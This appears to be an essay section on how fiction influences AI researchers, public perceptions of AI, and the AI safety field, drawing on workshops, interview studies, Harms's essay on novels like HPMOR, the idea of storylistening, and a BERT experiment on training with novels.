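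This example supports Dillon's case for giving literary scholars a role. Someone who reads every novel for its gadgets won't gain much from new authors on the common-room shelf. A scholar can get a group of researchers to ask whose point of view a story takes, who does the unpleasant work in it, and what the author had to assume to make the society function. The Chicago students said they learned from interpreting stories together like this. Liu, too, concludes that fiction's benefits are clearest when readers take on demanding stories and the text or their instructions encourage them to imagine the characters' minds.

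### The humanities in responsible AI

The UK is already paying for the arts and humanities to play a larger part in responsible AI. BRAID (Bridging Responsible AI Divides) is a £15.9 million programme based at the University of Edinburgh, with the Ada Lovelace Institute and the BBC as partners. The Arts and Humanities Research Council is funding it from 2022 to 2028. In *The Responsible AI Ecosystem*, a study for the programme, Tollon and Vallor (2025) argue that narrowly technical approaches overlook the values, communities and incentives that shape AI's direction.

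BRAID brings academics together with companies, policymakers and regulators, and its team includes specialists in moral philosophy, law, design, journalism and the arts. This approach differs from hoping that novels will improve individual researchers. Tollon and Vallor conclude from the history of responsible AI that good intentions are not enough and that the work must include the communities AI affects. A lawyer or community representative who takes part in a decision can raise a problem that nobody on the technical team would have thought of, however widely they had read.

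BRAID can fund research and introduce people to one another, but it can't make companies act on what they learn. Tollon and Vallor report that Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Twitter (now X) have all disbanded responsible AI teams since the race to sell generative AI began. In February 2025 Google also dropped its public promise not to develop AI for weapons.

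## How does fiction affect debates on AI safety and public ideas of AI?

Voters, customers and politicians also put pressure on AI companies. Many of these people watched films about intelligent machines long before they used one, so fiction could affect how AI develops without changing any researcher's mind.

### Common stories and missing ones

In 2017 and 2018 the Royal Society (the UK's national academy of sciences) and the Leverhulme Centre ran a project called AI Narratives on how the English-speaking West imagines AI. They held four workshops with more than 150 experts, including AI researchers, literary scholars, journalists and politicians. Schaffer-Goddard spoke at one of them. Dillon, Claire Craig and five others then co-wrote the Royal Society's report, *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018).

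The experts found that AI in fiction usually has a human body. This is partly because films need actors. Writers also tend to imagine machines doing people's jobs, such as C-3PO's translating in *Star Wars*. The bodies are often caricatures of men or women, such as the muscular Terminator or Ava, the beautiful robot in *Ex Machina*.

The stories are also extreme, and each hope has a matching fear. Machines that free people from work may also make them obsolete, and machines that keep people company may isolate them from one another. People's views of AI as good or bad seemed to depend largely on whether they thought humans would control it. One speaker analysed a large collection of film subtitles and found that films about AI repeatedly dealt with control or the loss of it.

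The paper's main concern is how far these stories are from the real technology. Exaggerated hopes can inflate a bubble and damage public trust when it bursts. Exaggerated fears can distract people from less dramatic problems, such as biased decisions and lost privacy, and lead governments to regulate the wrong things.

For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 academics online in the summer of 2020. The academics came from fields including computing, literature, education and AI ethics. The interviewers asked them what the common stories about AI were, who told them, how they differed from reality and what was missing.

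The interviewees described much the same extremes that had come up in the workshops, and blamed them on the media, science fiction writers and big technology companies. They mentioned *The Terminator* more than any other film. They wanted more stories about AI in ordinary life. One pointed out that AI does much of its good work in factories, farms and postal sorting, which stories rarely cover. Over half wanted to hear more about AI as a tool for artists and musicians.

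One interviewee, whose eyesight is too poor for driving, was eager for self-driving cars, but their partner distrusted computers and hated the idea. A story about a robot uprising has little room for such a couple, though a realist novelist could explore their disagreement in detail.

Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that they studied what experts believe about AI stories, not the stories themselves. Some of those beliefs are now badly outdated. Almost all the interviewees thought that superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence) belonged in fiction. One said much the same of human-level AI, and another called it "absolute nonsense" that AI could substitute for humans. ChatGPT came out about two years later, and AI systems now do skilled work in many fields, so experts can dismiss a story too soon when they judge it by the technology of their own day.

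AI researchers also have to deal with the public's expectations. *The challenges and writing practices of communicating artificial intelligence and machine learning* (Gallagher, Avgoustopoulos and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 108 of them about explaining their work amid hype. The interviews pointed to a "Hollywood effect", in which films like *The Terminator* mislead people about what AI can do, according to *Research project outcomes*, a 2024 summary from Notre Dame, which helped fund the project. This supports what Schaffer-Goddard and Dillon's interviewees said about having to answer such films, and it comes from a group more than five times as large. However, the researchers in the 2025 study also blamed news coverage for inflating both hopes and fears, and they described pressure to publish quickly at the expense of rigour.

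All three projects relied on experts' impressions of what the public thinks. The Royal Society had also asked members of the public directly, in discussions with AI researchers in 2016 and 2017. Few participants knew much about the technology, but when they considered a particular use of it, they asked what it was for, who would benefit and why anyone needed it. These questions are closer to Schaffer-Goddard's criticisms of the tech industry than to anything in *The Terminator*. This suggests that popular films don't prevent people from thinking sensibly about real systems.

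### Novels as a way into AI safety

Fiction may have had a more direct effect on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI from causing serious harm, including by escaping human control. The novelist Max Harms argues this in an essay accompanying *Red Heart*, his novel about China and human-level AI.

Harms's best-known example is *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, an online novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the dangers of superintelligence. In it, Harry investigates magic as a scientist would. Harms writes that the book was central in getting several AI researchers to work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and he names Neel Nanda, Alex Turner and Mihály Bárász.

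Harms says that several people in AI safety also credit his novel *Crystal Society* with alerting them to the risks. One commenter on the essay calls the series a major reason they became concerned. Another recalls a 2014 reunion of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning techniques, where a group looked for questions that would split the participants in half. The first question that did so was whether they were there because of Yudkowsky's novel.

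This testimony has the same weakness as the roboticist's memory of Asimov, because nobody knows what these people would have done without the book. Harms was also promoting a novel, and people who comment on an essay about the power of fiction probably enjoy fiction. The people at the reunion already belonged to Yudkowsky's wider circle, so the reunion is weak evidence about AI safety researchers in general.

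Harms came to the field through Yudkowsky's technical writing, and he hears no clear pattern in other people's accounts of how they got involved. He grew up on Frank Herbert's *Dune* and became a transhumanist, someone who wants to use technology to overcome human limits, but he admits that his temperament may explain both. He thinks that for every person who chose a career because of a story, several others had more ordinary reasons.

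These examples fit Schaffer-Goddard and Dillon's category of career choice, though the roboticist wanted to build something like what Asimov had described, while Harms's readers wanted to prevent what they had read about. *Crystal Society* also fits the category of imagined futures. The reader who praised the series said it had explained a few important concepts about intelligence, which led to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on superintelligence.

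*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* is harder to classify because it is about magic and scientific reasoning, not a future with AI. It may have drawn people to AI safety by making a way of thinking attractive and introducing them to others who shared it. That is closer to building a community, and it doesn't show that picturing an AI disaster makes people take the risk seriously.

### Do vivid stories distort judgement?

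People who value fiction about AI argue that it lets readers examine a possible future in detail. Harms points out that a novelist can take a disputed question, such as whether an AI system really wants power, settle it in the plot and follow the consequences. Readers may be less defensive when a character holds a view they reject. Fiction also keeps people reading. Harms has met many laypeople who finished *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, but would never have been motivated to read a technical paper half as long.

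The opposing argument is that detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to come true. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company will lose control of an AI system. A thriller might add that spies steal the system and that a tired engineer ignores the alarm. Even if half of all such failures involved a theft, and half of those an ignored alarm, the chance of the plot coming true would be only 2.5%. Readers may still find the thriller more believable than the statement that a company will lose control, even though a combination of events can't be more likely than any one of them alone. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

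Harms lists the fallacy among the reasons fiction persuades people, and he accepts that it helps false stories as much as true ones. He once confidently told someone at a party that Disney didn't own Disney World, because he had read a science fiction novel in which that was true.

Vivid stories could also distort which risks people worry about. One of Chubb and colleagues' interviewees said that Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark had written "wonderful stories" about superintelligence. The interviewee said these stories made superintelligence easy to discuss, but that didn't mean it was the greatest danger. Unfair loan decisions may already be hurting people, but they are harder to turn into a vivid story.

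This is a good reason to distrust a story as a forecast, but not to dismiss the danger it describes. The chance of losing control in the example above is still 10%, however silly the thriller is. Someone who rejects that risk because it sounds like *The Terminator* is also judging it by a film, and Chubb and colleagues' interviewees may have done something similar when they dismissed human-level AI as fiction.

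Exaggerated fear can also be useful. At the Royal Society's workshop on earlier technologies, some participants thought frightening images of nuclear power had encouraged people in the field to make safety part of their culture. But the same fears can lead people to reject a beneficial technology, so the nuclear example doesn't show that frightening the public is a good policy.

A story can help people see how a disaster might happen and what they might do about it. They need other evidence, such as tests of AI systems and records of past failures, to judge how likely that disaster is. Harms wants authors to point out what they are unsure about and let readers think it through before the plot settles it. That is good advice, but novelists also need to sell books, and dwelling on uncertainty can slow down a thriller.

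### Storylistening

Dillon and Craig put more of the responsibility on the audience. In *Storylistening* (2022), a short article based on their book, they argue that governments should gather evidence from stories and weigh it alongside scientific evidence. They contrast this with "storyimbibing", or getting drunk on a charismatic story. *From Storytelling and Narrative Persuasion to Storylistening and Narrative Evidence* (Dillon, Craig and Tasker, 2026) distinguishes storytelling, which people use to persuade, from storylistening, which they use to inform decisions. By that definition, most of Harms's essay is about storytelling.

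Dillon and Craig identify four uses of stories in public decisions. Stories can offer new points of view on a problem and show how groups see themselves, for which they cite the study of AI researchers' reading. They can also model how a society might work and help people anticipate the future. Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *Aurora*, for example, is set on a spaceship where nothing can be wasted. Readers can use it to think about what rules and skills a zero-waste society would need.

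Dillon and Craig address distortion by asking whether a story's details apply to the wider issue. They call this the story's "metonymic legitimacy", and say that not all stories have it. They also want everyone to have basic "narrative literacy". When a news report about AI includes a picture of the Terminator, a narratively literate reader would ask why it was included, without immediately deciding that it is irrelevant fiction or dangerous propaganda.

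A government panel on AI safety could use this approach by collecting many stories about loss of control. Literary scholars could identify what the stories assume, such as a single machine with a body, and which possibilities hardly anyone has written about. Engineers could then check whether the assumptions fit real systems, and estimate the risks separately.

For this to happen, advisory bodies would need to appoint humanities scholars, which they seldom do. Dillon and Craig cite a review which found that a major 2018 climate report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had 269 chapter authors, none of them from the humanities. The scholars would also have to explain what counts as rigour in their work and be willing to collaborate with governments as well as criticise them.

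Dillon, Craig and Tasker have tried storylistening on nuclear and space policy. According to *Future Uses of Space*, a page from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, their team for the space project analysed policy documents and stories about space, commissioned summaries of research, and held a workshop in London. The project produced a 55-page report, *Reading the Stars* (2024). Dillon is also supervising a doctoral project that uses stories to study the AI alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

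These projects show that storylistening can be done, but not that it leads to better decisions. As their example of a politician learning from fiction, Dillon and Craig write that the film *Contagion* helped Matt Hancock, the British health secretary during the COVID-19 pandemic, recognise the importance of an early vaccine strategy. The film happened to suggest a good policy, and a minister misled by a film would be less likely to mention it. A fair test would be to give several panels the same policy problem, give only some of them evidence from stories, and compare how many important risks each panel missed.

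### Novels as training data

Developers also train language models on novels, an influence of fiction on AI that Schaffer-Goddard and Dillon's study didn't cover. In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) tested the effect by training two versions of BERT, a 2018 Google model that learns by guessing hidden words. They trained each version on two billion words, one on Wikipedia alone and the other on three parts Wikipedia to one part novels. On novels that neither had seen, the version trained partly on fiction guessed 66% of the hidden words correctly, compared with 54% for the other. On Wikipedia articles it did slightly worse overall (63% against 65%), but better on pronouns such as "you" and "her" and on words such as "know", "want" and "could". When the models generated text, the Wikipedia version produced encyclopedia-like sentences about elections and hit singles, while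 about half of the other version's examples included dialogue. Roland and So conclude that novels help language models create plausible people who have intentions and respond to one another. The effect may be very different in size in today's chatbots, which are far larger and newer than BERT and go through further training. The experiment also didn't test whether stories about dangerous AI make a model behave more dangerously.
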